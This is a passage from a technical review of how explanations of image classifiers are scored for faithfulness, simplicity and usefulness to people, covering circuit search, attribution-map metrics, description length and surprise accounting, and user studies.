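Miller and colleagues also examined tiny transformers whose weights come from a known program, so the right circuit should be known too. Three search methods had seemed to miss part of it. In one of the transformers, the connection they seemed to miss carried only information about position, which is the same for every input, like unit *s*. The "right" circuit had been defined by replacing activations with zeros, while the search methods replaced them with activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues defined the right circuit using the same replacement as the search, all three methods found it perfectly.

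Hadad and colleagues have since found similar sensitivity in small vision networks. One search for circuits replaced the missing parts' activations with zeros, and another used averages. They then used a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network, to check whether each circuit stayed within tolerance for every combination of activations the missing parts could have across a continuous range of inputs. A third search used the verifier at every step.

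| Replacement during the search | MNIST: neurons kept | MNIST: circuits that pass | CIFAR-10: filters kept | CIFAR-10: circuits that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20.0 | 58.0% | 65.1 | 46.4% |
| Average activation | 19.2 | 55.7% | 64.1 | 33.3% |
| Every value in the range (verified) | 17.0 | 100% | 65.6 | 100% |

The verified circuits score 100% by construction, while about half of the ordinary circuits fail. The guarantee doesn't require larger circuits, and on MNIST the verified ones are even smaller, perhaps because zero often lies outside the range that they have to tolerate. The test checks the worst case, so a failure doesn't mean that a typical replacement would break the circuit. The verified search is also much slower, taking about 12 minutes per circuit on MNIST and 90 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with a fraction of a second for the others, and current verifiers can't handle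 the largest networks.

For large vision transformers, Żukowska and colleagues take the replacement activations from a copy of the photograph in which an image generator has painted over the object. This keeps the input realistic. But the background is the same in both pictures, so replacing activations on connections that carry only background information makes no difference, and the circuit leaves those connections out. They intend this, because they want circuits for objects. But for the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow, the circuit would omit the snow, which is the most important cue.

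### Eighty-five circuits in one tiny network

Even with a fixed replacement, many circuits may get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted these circuits in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

They first tried every possible circuit, running each on its own with all other neurons and connections removed. They found 85 that computed XOR without error.

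They then looked for interpretations of each circuit, in which every neuron acts as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both its inputs are 0, 0.4 when only the second is 1, 0.6 when only the first is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If activations above 0.2 count as 1, the neuron is an OR gate. With a threshold of 0.8 it is an AND gate, and with 0.5 it copies its first input. The interpretation of the next layer has to fit the chosen gate, but often several choices work. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

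Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that the two inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched the same network perfectly, and there were 159 perfect ways to assign their steps to neurons.

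As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments of algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. The circuit figures are underestimates, because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that excluded more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

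They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and searched its last few layers, which have three neurons each before the single output. These layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Adding all the earlier layers to any of these gives a valid circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least as many.

Some of the 85 circuits are probably padded versions of others, because a valid circuit usually remains valid if one adds a connection that does nothing. The search also tested only whether each circuit gives the right answers. It didn't test for completeness, which would have ruled out unit *a* on its own in the earlier example. Stricter criteria might shorten the list considerably. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely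 different account of the computation.

In large networks nobody can count all the circuits, but repeated searches give some idea of how much they vary. When Żukowska and colleagues searched for the circuit for the same class using different sets of 128 images, the results overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical. They attribute the differences to redundancy in the network, but some of the variation probably comes from using too few images, since the overlap increased steadily with the number of images.

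### Is one good circuit enough?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that several valid explanations are acceptable if each serves its purpose. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's answers can use any of the 85 circuits.

Żukowska and colleagues' work gives this reply some support. The image-and-text model CLIP tends to misclassify a photograph if someone writes the name of another object on it. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits that carry this effect and suppressed the corresponding activations. With large text, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing activations for the same number of random connections had a much weaker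 effect. These figures are averages over many circuits, so the defence evidently doesn't depend on finding a single correct circuit.

The reply is weaker when the purpose is to know what the network computes internally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match too. They argue that each model has a unique ideal explanation of the second kind. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) similarly argues that faithfulness and completeness scores for vision circuits reflect only the final output and can't guarantee that the circuit matches the internal computation.

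Checking the intermediate steps is reasonable, but it may not narrow the explanations down to one. The algorithms that Méloux and colleagues matched to the XOR network had passed such a check, and there were still 159 ways to assign them. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving any out.

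### Unreadable circuits and missing pixels

None of these scores measures whether a person can understand the circuit. A circuit of 17 MNIST neurons is small, but neither its size nor its length in bits shows what any of the neurons detect. Hamblin and colleagues draw their 13-kernel circuit as a diagram with a feature visualisation for each filter, so a reader's understanding depends on those pictures. A picture as misleading as Geirhos and colleagues' donut would give the reader the wrong idea without changing the circuit's score.

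A circuit score also doesn't show which pixels mattered in a particular image, because the circuit usually covers a whole class or task. Hamblin and colleagues narrowed this down somewhat for a filter that responds to both terriers and metal objects, by extracting a separate circuit for each group of images. But even a circuit for one photograph is a list of kernels, and each kernel is applied to every part of the picture. In the decoy digits, one network's circuit could start from the corner squares and another's from the strokes, and both could have a faithfulness of 1. To find out which cue a network uses, one would still have to trace the circuit back to the image or make an attribution map.

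## How is simplicity measured, and can it be merged with faithfulness into one number?

The size of a circuit is the number of its units or connections, and the size of a prototype explanation is the number of its prototypes. Counting works less well for attribution maps, because many methods give almost every pixel a nonzero value. Most simplicity scores for maps therefore measure how concentrated the attribution is.

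### Entropy and the Gini index

Bhatt and colleagues define the complexity of a map as its entropy. They first turn the attributions into shares of the total, ignoring signs:

*p_i* = |*φ_i*| / Σ_j |*φ_j*|, complexity = −Σ_i *p_i* ln *p_i*

If one pixel has all the attribution, the entropy is 0. If all *d* pixels have equal shares, the entropy reaches its maximum of ln *d*, which is 6.66 for an MNIST image.

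Sparseness uses the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied it to attribution maps. With the absolute attributions sorted from the smallest, *φ*₍₁₎, to the largest, *φ*₍d₎,

*G* = 1 − 2 Σ_k ( *φ*₍k₎ / Σ_j *φ*₍j₎ ) · ( *d* − *k* + ½ ) / *d*

The index is 0 if all pixels have equal attributions and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of the total attribution. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) uses this formula and assumes that sparser maps are easier for people to understand.

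Three attribution maps of a 6 × 6 image show a problem with that assumption. Each assigns 1 to some pixels and 0 to the rest.

| Map | Entropy (low is simple) | Gini index (high is simple) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine pixels in a 3 × 3 square | 2.20 | 0.75 |
| Nine pixels scattered over the image | 2.20 | 0.75 |
| Four pixels scattered over the image | **1.39** | **0.89** |

Moving the nine pixels apart changes neither score, because neither formula uses their positions. Four isolated specks score better than the compact square, although most people would probably find the square easier to take in and describe.

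The two scores can also disagree. Suppose one map splits its attribution evenly between two of four regions, and another gives 79% to one region and 7% to each of the others. The first map is simpler by entropy (0.69 against 0.74, where lower is simpler) because two of its regions get nothing, but the second is simpler by the Gini index (0.54 against 0.50, where higher is simpler).

Attempts to make maps more accurate can make them less simple. Averaging maps is a natural response when methods disagree, and Bhatt and colleagues prove that the average map is no further from the ideal map than the individual maps are on average. But the average can be much more complex. In their example, the maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1) both have an entropy of 0, while their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum entropy for two features. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose moving from the individual maps towards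 the average only as long as the entropy keeps falling.

### How many pixels does the prediction need?

Entropy and the Gini index use only the map, so a map of random specks can get an excellent score. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, proposed a measure that also uses the network. To compute the effective complexity, the evaluator keeps the *k* top-ranked features at their actual values, lets the others vary, and measures how far the prediction strays:

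*k** = the smallest *k* for which E[ loss | top *k* features fixed ] < ε

A map that ranks irrelevant pixels first needs more pixels to keep the loss below ε, so this measure of simplicity already partly measures faithfulness. The result also depends on the tolerance ε. In the four-feature example, where the full output was 20 and missing features became zero, features are added in the order each map ranks them. Keeping 90% of the output takes three features for (12, 3, 2, 1), three for (2, 4, 3, 1) and all four for (2, 1, 4, 3). Keeping 30% takes three, two and two, respectively. The map (2, 1, 4, 3) is therefore the most complex at 90% but ties for simplest at 30%.

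The name "effective complexity" can also be misleading, because Klein and colleagues use it in LATEC for the number of attributions above a threshold, which they compute without running the network. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, treats this count and the measure that requires running the model as separate scores.

One can also do without a map and search directly for the smallest set *S* of pixels or patches that suffices for the prediction:

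minimise |*S*| subject to *p_c*(*x_S*) ≥ τ · *p_c*(*x*)

where *x_S* is the image with everything outside *S* replaced and τ is the share of the original confidence that has to remain. Jiang, Khorram and Li, in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, did this for large networks with τ = 0.9. They divided each photograph into a coarse grid, typically 7 × 7 patches, because a search over single pixels might find an arbitrary pattern that tricks the network. They filled the rest with zeros or a blurred copy, and accepted a set if no smaller set within it also reached the threshold.

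One photograph often had several sufficient sets of patches. Older convolutional networks could classify an image confidently from any of several small sets, sometimes more confidently than from the whole image. Transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, tended to combine evidence from more patches. Jiang and colleagues traced much of the difference to how the networks rescale activations between layers. The size of a sufficient set therefore depends partly on the network, and a larger set doesn't mean the explanation is worse. Showing only one set is simple, but it hides the alternatives the network could have used.

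### First for simplicity, near the bottom for faithfulness

LATEC ranked its 17 methods on images by entropy, the Gini index and the threshold count. LRP came first and expected gradients came last by all three measures. But for faithfulness, expected gradients was among the best methods, while LRP ranked between 11th and 16th by ten of the 11 scores. LRP came first by the remaining score, which measures whether images with similar maps get the same label.

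Klein and colleagues explain LRP's results by its tendency to attribute the output to a very small set of pixels. This set omits important pixels, which makes the map less faithful but simpler.

Averaging may partly explain why expected gradients did poorly, since integrated gradients, the method it averages, ranked third for simplicity. DeepLIFT ranked second, but its averaged version, DeepSHAP, had an average rank of 7. This pattern fits Bhatt and colleagues' two-feature example, although LATEC did not test averaging separately.

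Klein and colleagues doubt that the three measures match human judgement. Grad-CAM had an average complexity rank of 12 and attention rollout had 15.7, yet the maps from such methods looked to them more localised and less noisy than most others. They attribute this mismatch to all three measures treating each pixel independently, which favours methods that pick out a few single pixels over those that highlight a region. The measures almost always agreed with one another, but because they share this fault, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

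Klein and colleagues suspect that the measures work better on images as small as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, for which researchers first presented them. But the 6 × 6 maps suggest that the problem exists at small sizes too. Their doubt about the measures comes from looking at maps, not from a study with participants, and they recommend either new measures or careful user studies. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) similarly calls entropy convenient to compute but possibly unlike complexity as people think of it.

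### Small on the page, complex in the network

The number of highlighted pixels also says little about how hard it was for the network to find what they contain. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured this for 10,000 features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They checked how well a simple linear formula could recover each feature *z* from each of the network's *n* layers:

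complexity = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ_ℓ *I*(layer ℓ → *z*)

Here *I* is the amount of information about the feature that can be extracted from layer ℓ. Complexity is low for a feature available from the first layers on and high for one that appears only at the end. Detectors for grass and sky were simple, while those for ears and other structured parts were complex. An attribution map of a sky detector might cover half a photograph and a map of an ear detector only a small patch, so counting pixels could rank the sky detector as the more complex of the two.

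Explanations by example need another count, and Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use the number of examples. They doubt that one set of measures can cover every kind of explanation. They tested three ways of choosing six prototypes per digit for a small network trained on rotated MNIST images. The three explanations were equally simple by this count but gave different impressions of the network. The prototypes chosen by one method, K-medoids, represented the network's predictions most faithfully but were the least varied. Someone who looked at its prototypes for "4" might conclude that the network recognizes a 4 only if its top is open, though another method's prototypes included a 4 with a closed top.

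### Counting in bits

Pixels, prototypes and connections are different units, so one cannot directly compare a map of 50 pixels with a circuit of 17 neurons. Description length replaces them with a common unit, the number of bits needed to write the explanation in an agreed code. It also offers a way to include faithfulness, because one can count the bits needed to correct whatever the explanation gets wrong:

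total length = bits for the explanation + bits for the corrections

A short but inaccurate explanation needs many corrections, while a lookup table of every output needs none but is very long. The best explanation has the lowest total length, counting both the explanation and its corrections.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives approximate lengths for several kinds of model. A linear rule with *n* features takes on the order of *n* log *n* bits, and a rule that compares an input with *m* stored examples of *d* numbers each takes on the order of *md* log(*md*). By this count, ten images of digits used as prototypes are far longer than a linear rule with ten features, because each image contains 784 numbers, though a person might still prefer the images.

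An explanation's description length depends on the code as well as on the explanation. For the three maps of the 6 × 6 image, suppose the reader already knows how many pixels each map highlights. There are 94,143,280 ways to choose nine of the 36 pixels, so naming nine takes 26.5 bits, while naming four takes 15.8. But if the code has a special word for a 3 × 3 square, giving the square's position takes only 4 bits, because there are 16 possibilities, plus perhaps one more bit to announce that a square is coming. The square is therefore more complex than the four specks if the code lists pixels, but much simpler if the code has a word for squares. Description length can correct the fault of entropy and the Gini index, but only if someone first decides which shapes get short names.

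### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, applies a similar idea to neural networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so correctly calling a fair coin toss has a surprise of 1 bit. The first term counts the choices or coincidences in the explanation. The second measures how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation.

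ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two results. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values. Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss and carries one bit of surprise, so the behaviour has 256 bits of surprise in total.

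The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so specifying this takes 1 bit. An OR gate with two random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits.

The next step compares the NOT gates in the two halves. In the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other does not, while in later layers the two halves match. This pattern covers 15 pairs of connections and takes 15 bits to specify. It implies that the two inputs to the final gate tend to be opposites, which raises the probability of TRUE to 78.125%.

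Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. The seven such pairs add another 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half is now the negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
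| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | **23** |

The final explanation is by far the best, and a person would recognise it as the reason. ARC generated the top half at random and built the bottom half by negating it, so a shorter explanation is unlikely to exist. The pattern of NOT gates in the third row improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so a search that kept only large improvements would discard it and never reach the full explanation.

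ARC also has a rule for when to stop looking for a better explanation. There is no reason to expect one if the total surprise matches the number of bits of selection that went into producing the behaviour. By this rule, a lookup table adequately explains a network that has only memorised its answers.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

ARC has also supported work on compact proofs by Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others. They trained a small transformer on a simple numerical task and wrote several formal proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the exact accuracy. The shortest proves only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any model. Between these extremes, a proof that uses more of the network's structure can guarantee a higher accuracy at the same length.

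When an explanation is written as a proof, the proof's length measures simplicity, and the tightness of its bound measures how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for. Every step has to follow, so an unproved guess about the mechanism doesn't count, even if it is correct. But length and tightness have different units, so the method produces a set of trade-offs and no single best proof.

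ARC thinks that such guarantees are unworkable for large networks. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between any two parts, even if the interaction hardly matters in practice, and these allowances loosen the bound. In ARC's example from an image classifier, an early curve detector excites a later one. To guarantee the later unit's response, one would have to prove that no other neuron cancels the early unit's effect. In its heuristic explanations, ARC instead assumes that no such neuron exists until someone points one out. On the small transformer, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

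But a heuristic explanation, however few bits it takes, can be overturned by a fact that nobody noticed. It therefore can't help an engineer who wants to prove that small changes in grey level never alter the classification of a 4.

### Ten parameters, then 432

Neither demonstration used an image classifier, and both used tiny models. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks on sequences, such as finding the position of the second-largest number. ARC uses them to test how far a complete explanation can go.

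The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and handles sequences of two numbers. It is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. ARC divided the possible inputs into regions in which the network's output is a simple linear formula, and counted the bits needed to explain its accuracy:

- 14 bits for the signs of the parameters and for whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size.
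- 4 bits for which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions.
- About 22 bits for the near-equality of the two coefficients in the other two regions.

The total is about 40 bits. ARC considers this a full understanding, because training plausibly had to select the parameters about that precisely.

ARC believes it also more or less understands a network with 32 parameters that is 98.5% accurate. It has not fully understood the next network it studied closely, which has 432 parameters and is 95.3% accurate on sequences of ten numbers. ARC identified several neurons that track the largest number seen so far, or the largest excluding one position, and used the idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand. But it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design, or use its partial understanding to estimate the trained network's accuracy adequately. Checking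 each region separately doesn't help, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

A LeNet has tens of thousands of parameters, so nobody is close to scoring a full explanation of even a small digit classifier in this way. ARC has shifted its attention to a more practical test, which compares an estimate's error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. ARC generally considers this easier than full understanding, but says that matching random sampling on the 432-parameter network would still be a major breakthrough.

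### What one has to decide before counting

Surprise accounting produces one number, but only after someone has chosen a language, an exchange rate and a behaviour. The 6 × 6 maps showed how a different language can reverse a ranking. Rao cites a standard theorem that limits this effect. Switching from one general programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. That many bits hardly matter in a description of a million bits, but they can easily outweigh the difference between two explanations of 16 and 26 bits.

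Even when length and error are both measured in bits, the trade-off between them depends on the number of cases. In ARC's circuit, the observation about the final OR gate takes 1 bit to state and leaves 0.415 bits of surprise per input, while the full explanation totals 23 bits however many inputs there are. Over 256 inputs, the full explanation's total is lower by 84 bits. If only 50 of those inputs mattered, the OR gate observation would have the lower total, at 21.75 bits. An image classifier has no natural number of cases. One could count the 10,000 MNIST test images or all 2^784 black-and-white images of that size, and the second choice would make almost any reduction in error worth a much longer explanation.

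Evaluators also have to specify which behaviour is being explained. Suppose a network can use both the strokes and the corner squares of the decoy digits. A short account of how it reads the squares may fully explain its accuracy on images whose squares match the label. To explain its accuracy on images with random squares, the account has to cover the strokes. Neither explanation would necessarily tell a bank customer why the network misread one digit.

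ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a related loophole. If the task is to estimate a network's average output, an explanation can state the average without explaining it. ARC therefore requires an explanation to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. This closes the loophole, but someone still has to choose the range of questions, which amounts to choosing what the explanation is for.

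A low total also doesn't guarantee that a person can read the explanation. ARC intends its formal explanations for use by algorithms, not people, and expects that an explanation of a network may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. Even a short explanation can be unreadable, because a code is kept short partly by omitting what the reader is assumed to know. For example, the 4 bits that specify the square are meaningless without the list of 16 positions.

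### Can an exact explanation be simpler than the model?

Rao proves a limit that applies in any language, up to a constant. He treats an explanation as a function *g* that takes the same inputs as the model *f*, and measures complexity by *K*, the length of the shortest computer program that computes the function. For some constant *c*,

if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, then *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for at least one input *x*

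The proof is that if *g* gave the same output as *f* on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also be a program for *f*, so *f* could not be more complex than *g*. This formalizes Rudin's argument that a perfectly faithful explanation of a black box would be the model itself.

The precise result is weaker than it sounds, because *K*(*f*) measures the complexity of the function, not of the network that computes it. The tiny XOR network in which Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits has dozens of connections, but "output 1 if exactly one input is 1" reproduces all its answers. A large network may also compute a function much simpler than its list of weights. No algorithm can calculate *K* for every function, so there is no general way to check how much simpler.

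The theorem also guarantees only one disagreement, which might be on an image of random noise. An explanation that has to match the model only on handwritten digits, or only on images close to one particular 4, can be much simpler than the model without making any errors on those images. Rao proves a result of this kind for local explanations. An attribution map or a single counterfactual is not a function from images to classes, so the theorem does not apply to it unless someone adds a rule for turning it into predictions.

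Rao recommends judging explanation methods by an explicit trade-off between complexity and error. For each length *k*, he defines ε(*k*) as the smallest error that any explanation of at most *k* bits can achieve. This curve never rises as *k* grows, because a higher limit still allows all the shorter explanations. Like *K*, the exact curve cannot be computed in general, but one can plot the length and error of actual explanations. An explanation that is both shorter and more accurate than another is better however one weighs length against error. If it is shorter but less accurate, the choice depends on how much error the user can tolerate.

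## Does a good score for one goal predict success at another?

Evaluators value a low deletion area or a high Gini index mainly because they hope the explanation will also do well on other tests and help someone with a task. Researchers have checked the first hope by optimising explanations for one score and computing others, and the second by giving explanations to people.

### Training an explainer on the score

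Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a second network, the explainer, to draw attribution maps for a fixed classifier. With equal weights on the two scores, and leaving out a small penalty described below, the explainer learns to minimise

loss = deletion area − insertion area

Ordinary training can't do this directly, because both scores depend only on the order of the attributions. If one region has an attribution of 0.50 and another has 0.49, small changes to either have no effect until the second overtakes the first, and then the score jumps. Schinagl and colleagues therefore use a soft ordering, in which a region can belong partly to several ranks. A deletion step might remove 70% of one region and 30% of another, so the score changes smoothly. The explainer can also take a few extra training steps on the image it is explaining.

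Some researchers who train explainers to optimise these scores don't want whatever map scores best. During training they rank the squares of a grid, vary its size and penalise isolated peaks. An explainer that could rank single pixels might learn to exploit weaknesses of the classifier.

The table shows results for a vision transformer on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. TIS removes subsets of patches from the transformer's input, and MDA searches for the best-scoring map for each image separately. For the last two columns, the evaluator multiplies each image by its map, scaled from 0 to 1, and records the average percentage drop in confidence and the share of images on which confidence rises.

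| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Confidence drop (low is good) | Confidence rises (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | **11.2%** | **45.6%** |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% | 13.3% |
| Trained explainer | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| Trained explainer, three extra steps | **0.122** | **0.649** | 12.5% | 42.3% |

With extra steps, the explainer scores best on deletion and insertion, which it optimises, but worse than TIS on the other two scores. MDA also optimises deletion and insertion, and it does very badly on the other two. On a transformer with larger patches, however, the explainer with extra steps also had the smallest drop in confidence. A larger drop doesn't show that a map is unfaithful, because a map that gives every pixel a 1 leaves the image unchanged and so gets a perfect score of zero.

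Some of the gain carried over to ROAD. On a smaller set of images, the explainer without extra steps also came first on that metric, with 0.555 against 0.543 for TIS and 0.498 for MDA. But ROAD also removes pixels in order of attribution, so it closely resembles the training objective.

In another experiment, Schinagl and colleagues retrained the transformer with a small white circle in every training image of sunglasses, until it labelled all such test images correctly. The explainer, which had learned from the original transformer, at first highlighted ordinary features of the picture. It highlighted the circle only after several extra steps on the altered classifier. They present this as a success for the extra steps, but someone debugging the classifier with only the fast version, which omits those steps, would have missed the fault. This is only one illustrated case, so it doesn't show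 how often such faults would be missed.

Their results also show that which method scores higher can depend on the score's settings. TIS beats MDA on insertion by 0.638 to 0.611 when the scores are averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements. MDA wins by 0.856 to 0.761 under the evaluation settings its designers use, which adapt the blur to each image and include only high-confidence images.

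### Settings that pick the winner

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, ask what someone could do with this freedom on purpose. They listed settings that are common in the literature: three sizes for the batch of pixels removed at each step, three replacements (two kinds of noise and a blur), and normalising the map or not. That gives 18 combinations. To favour a method *m*, they look for the combination *a* that maximises

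*F_a*(*m*) − Σ_{m′≠m} *F_a*(*m′*)

where *F_a* is the faithfulness score under those settings, signed so that high is good. The search can succeed by improving the favoured method or by hurting its rivals.

The table shows the area under the deletion curve for a LeNet that detects pneumonia in small chest X-rays. Lower values are better, and only values in the same row are comparable.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
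|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (default) | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Any of the three methods can rank first, depending on the settings. On MNIST, changing the replacement from uniform noise to blur was enough to move LRP from last place to first. On ImageNet, however, the gradient stayed first whichever method the settings were chosen to favour, although its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3.8 to 0.45. A researcher who tries a few settings and keeps the ones that seem to work may get the same result without meaning to cheat.

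As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every combination of settings and average the ranks. On their scale, where 0 is best, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, although the gradient had ranked first on three of the four datasets under the default settings. An average over 18 settings is harder to manipulate than a single result, but researchers still have to choose which settings to include, and Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a bad choice could make the problem worse.

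### Learning to predict a classifier

Even if the scores agreed, that would not show that an explanation helps people. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether attribution maps teach people to predict a classifier's output. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the responses of about 720 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and maps. They then predicted its output on seven new images without maps, because a map might give away the prediction without teaching them anything about the classifier.

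The score compares these people with others who trained without maps:

utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

One of the three tasks used a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the background. Another used leaves from two plant families that a layperson can't easily tell apart. The last used kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confuses. Half of the predictions shown in that task were wrong. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without the classifier. In the table, bold marks results significantly better than training without maps.

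| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

A method's success did not transfer reliably even between three tasks with the same goal. By the last round of the husky task, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84% of the classifier's outputs, against 63% for those without maps. The plain gradient was one of the two least useful methods on the husky task but one of the two most useful on the leaf task. No method helped on the fox task.

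Colin and colleagues then compared utility with deletion scores. The relation was weak and possibly negative, and the least useful methods on the first two tasks had some of the best deletion scores. One plausible reason is that Grad-CAM highlights a broad area. A broad area over the snow is easy to read, but it gets a worse deletion score because it includes pixels that don't matter.

Simplicity, measured by how far JPEG could compress each map, predicted usefulness a little better. Unlike entropy or the Gini index, this measure depends on how the pixels are arranged, so a smooth region counts as simpler than scattered specks. Simpler maps were clearly more useful on the husky task, but the result on leaves was inconclusive.

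Neither faithfulness nor simplicity explains why the maps failed on foxes, where they were about as faithful and as simple as on the other tasks. Colin and colleagues suspect the maps failed because they can highlight the ears of both kinds of fox without showing what about the ears matters. Their finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions in the two classes looked more alike supports this explanation. Three tasks are too few to establish it, but if it is right, a more faithful map would not have helped.

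### Is the classifier right this time?

Someone who uses a classifier at work may only want to know whether to accept its answer, not to predict it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 online participants an image with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a map or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One type of map came from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. Another came from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score as high as possible.

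The classifier labeled a third of the images correctly and a third incorrectly. The remaining third were adversarial examples, which it also mislabeled. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | **61.7%** |
| Object-finder map | 72.1% | **61.7%** |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
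| Three similar images | **76.1%** | 57.2% |

Similar images helped most on ImageNet but did harm on dogs, probably because laypeople can't tell similar breeds apart. The result on dogs depended on the mix of test images, though. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how common they are, similar images came first on dogs too, with 82.9%.

The object finder did about as well as Grad-CAM, so any benefit people got from heat maps here apparently didn't depend on information about the classifier. That makes sense for this goal, since a person can check a label against the picture without knowing how the classifier reached it.

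For correctly classified images, Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with three localisation scores, which measure whether the map covers the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, so localisation accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in accuracy. They did not test faithfulness scores.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested heat maps and prototypes on the same tasks, running 19 studies with 50 participants each. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions. The prototypes came from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. In one task, participants saw a bird, four possible predictions without class names and an explanation of each, and chose the prediction they thought was right. In the other, they saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether to believe the prediction.

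| Explanation | Chose the right prediction out of four | Rejected a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **71.2%** | 32.8% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 42.4% |
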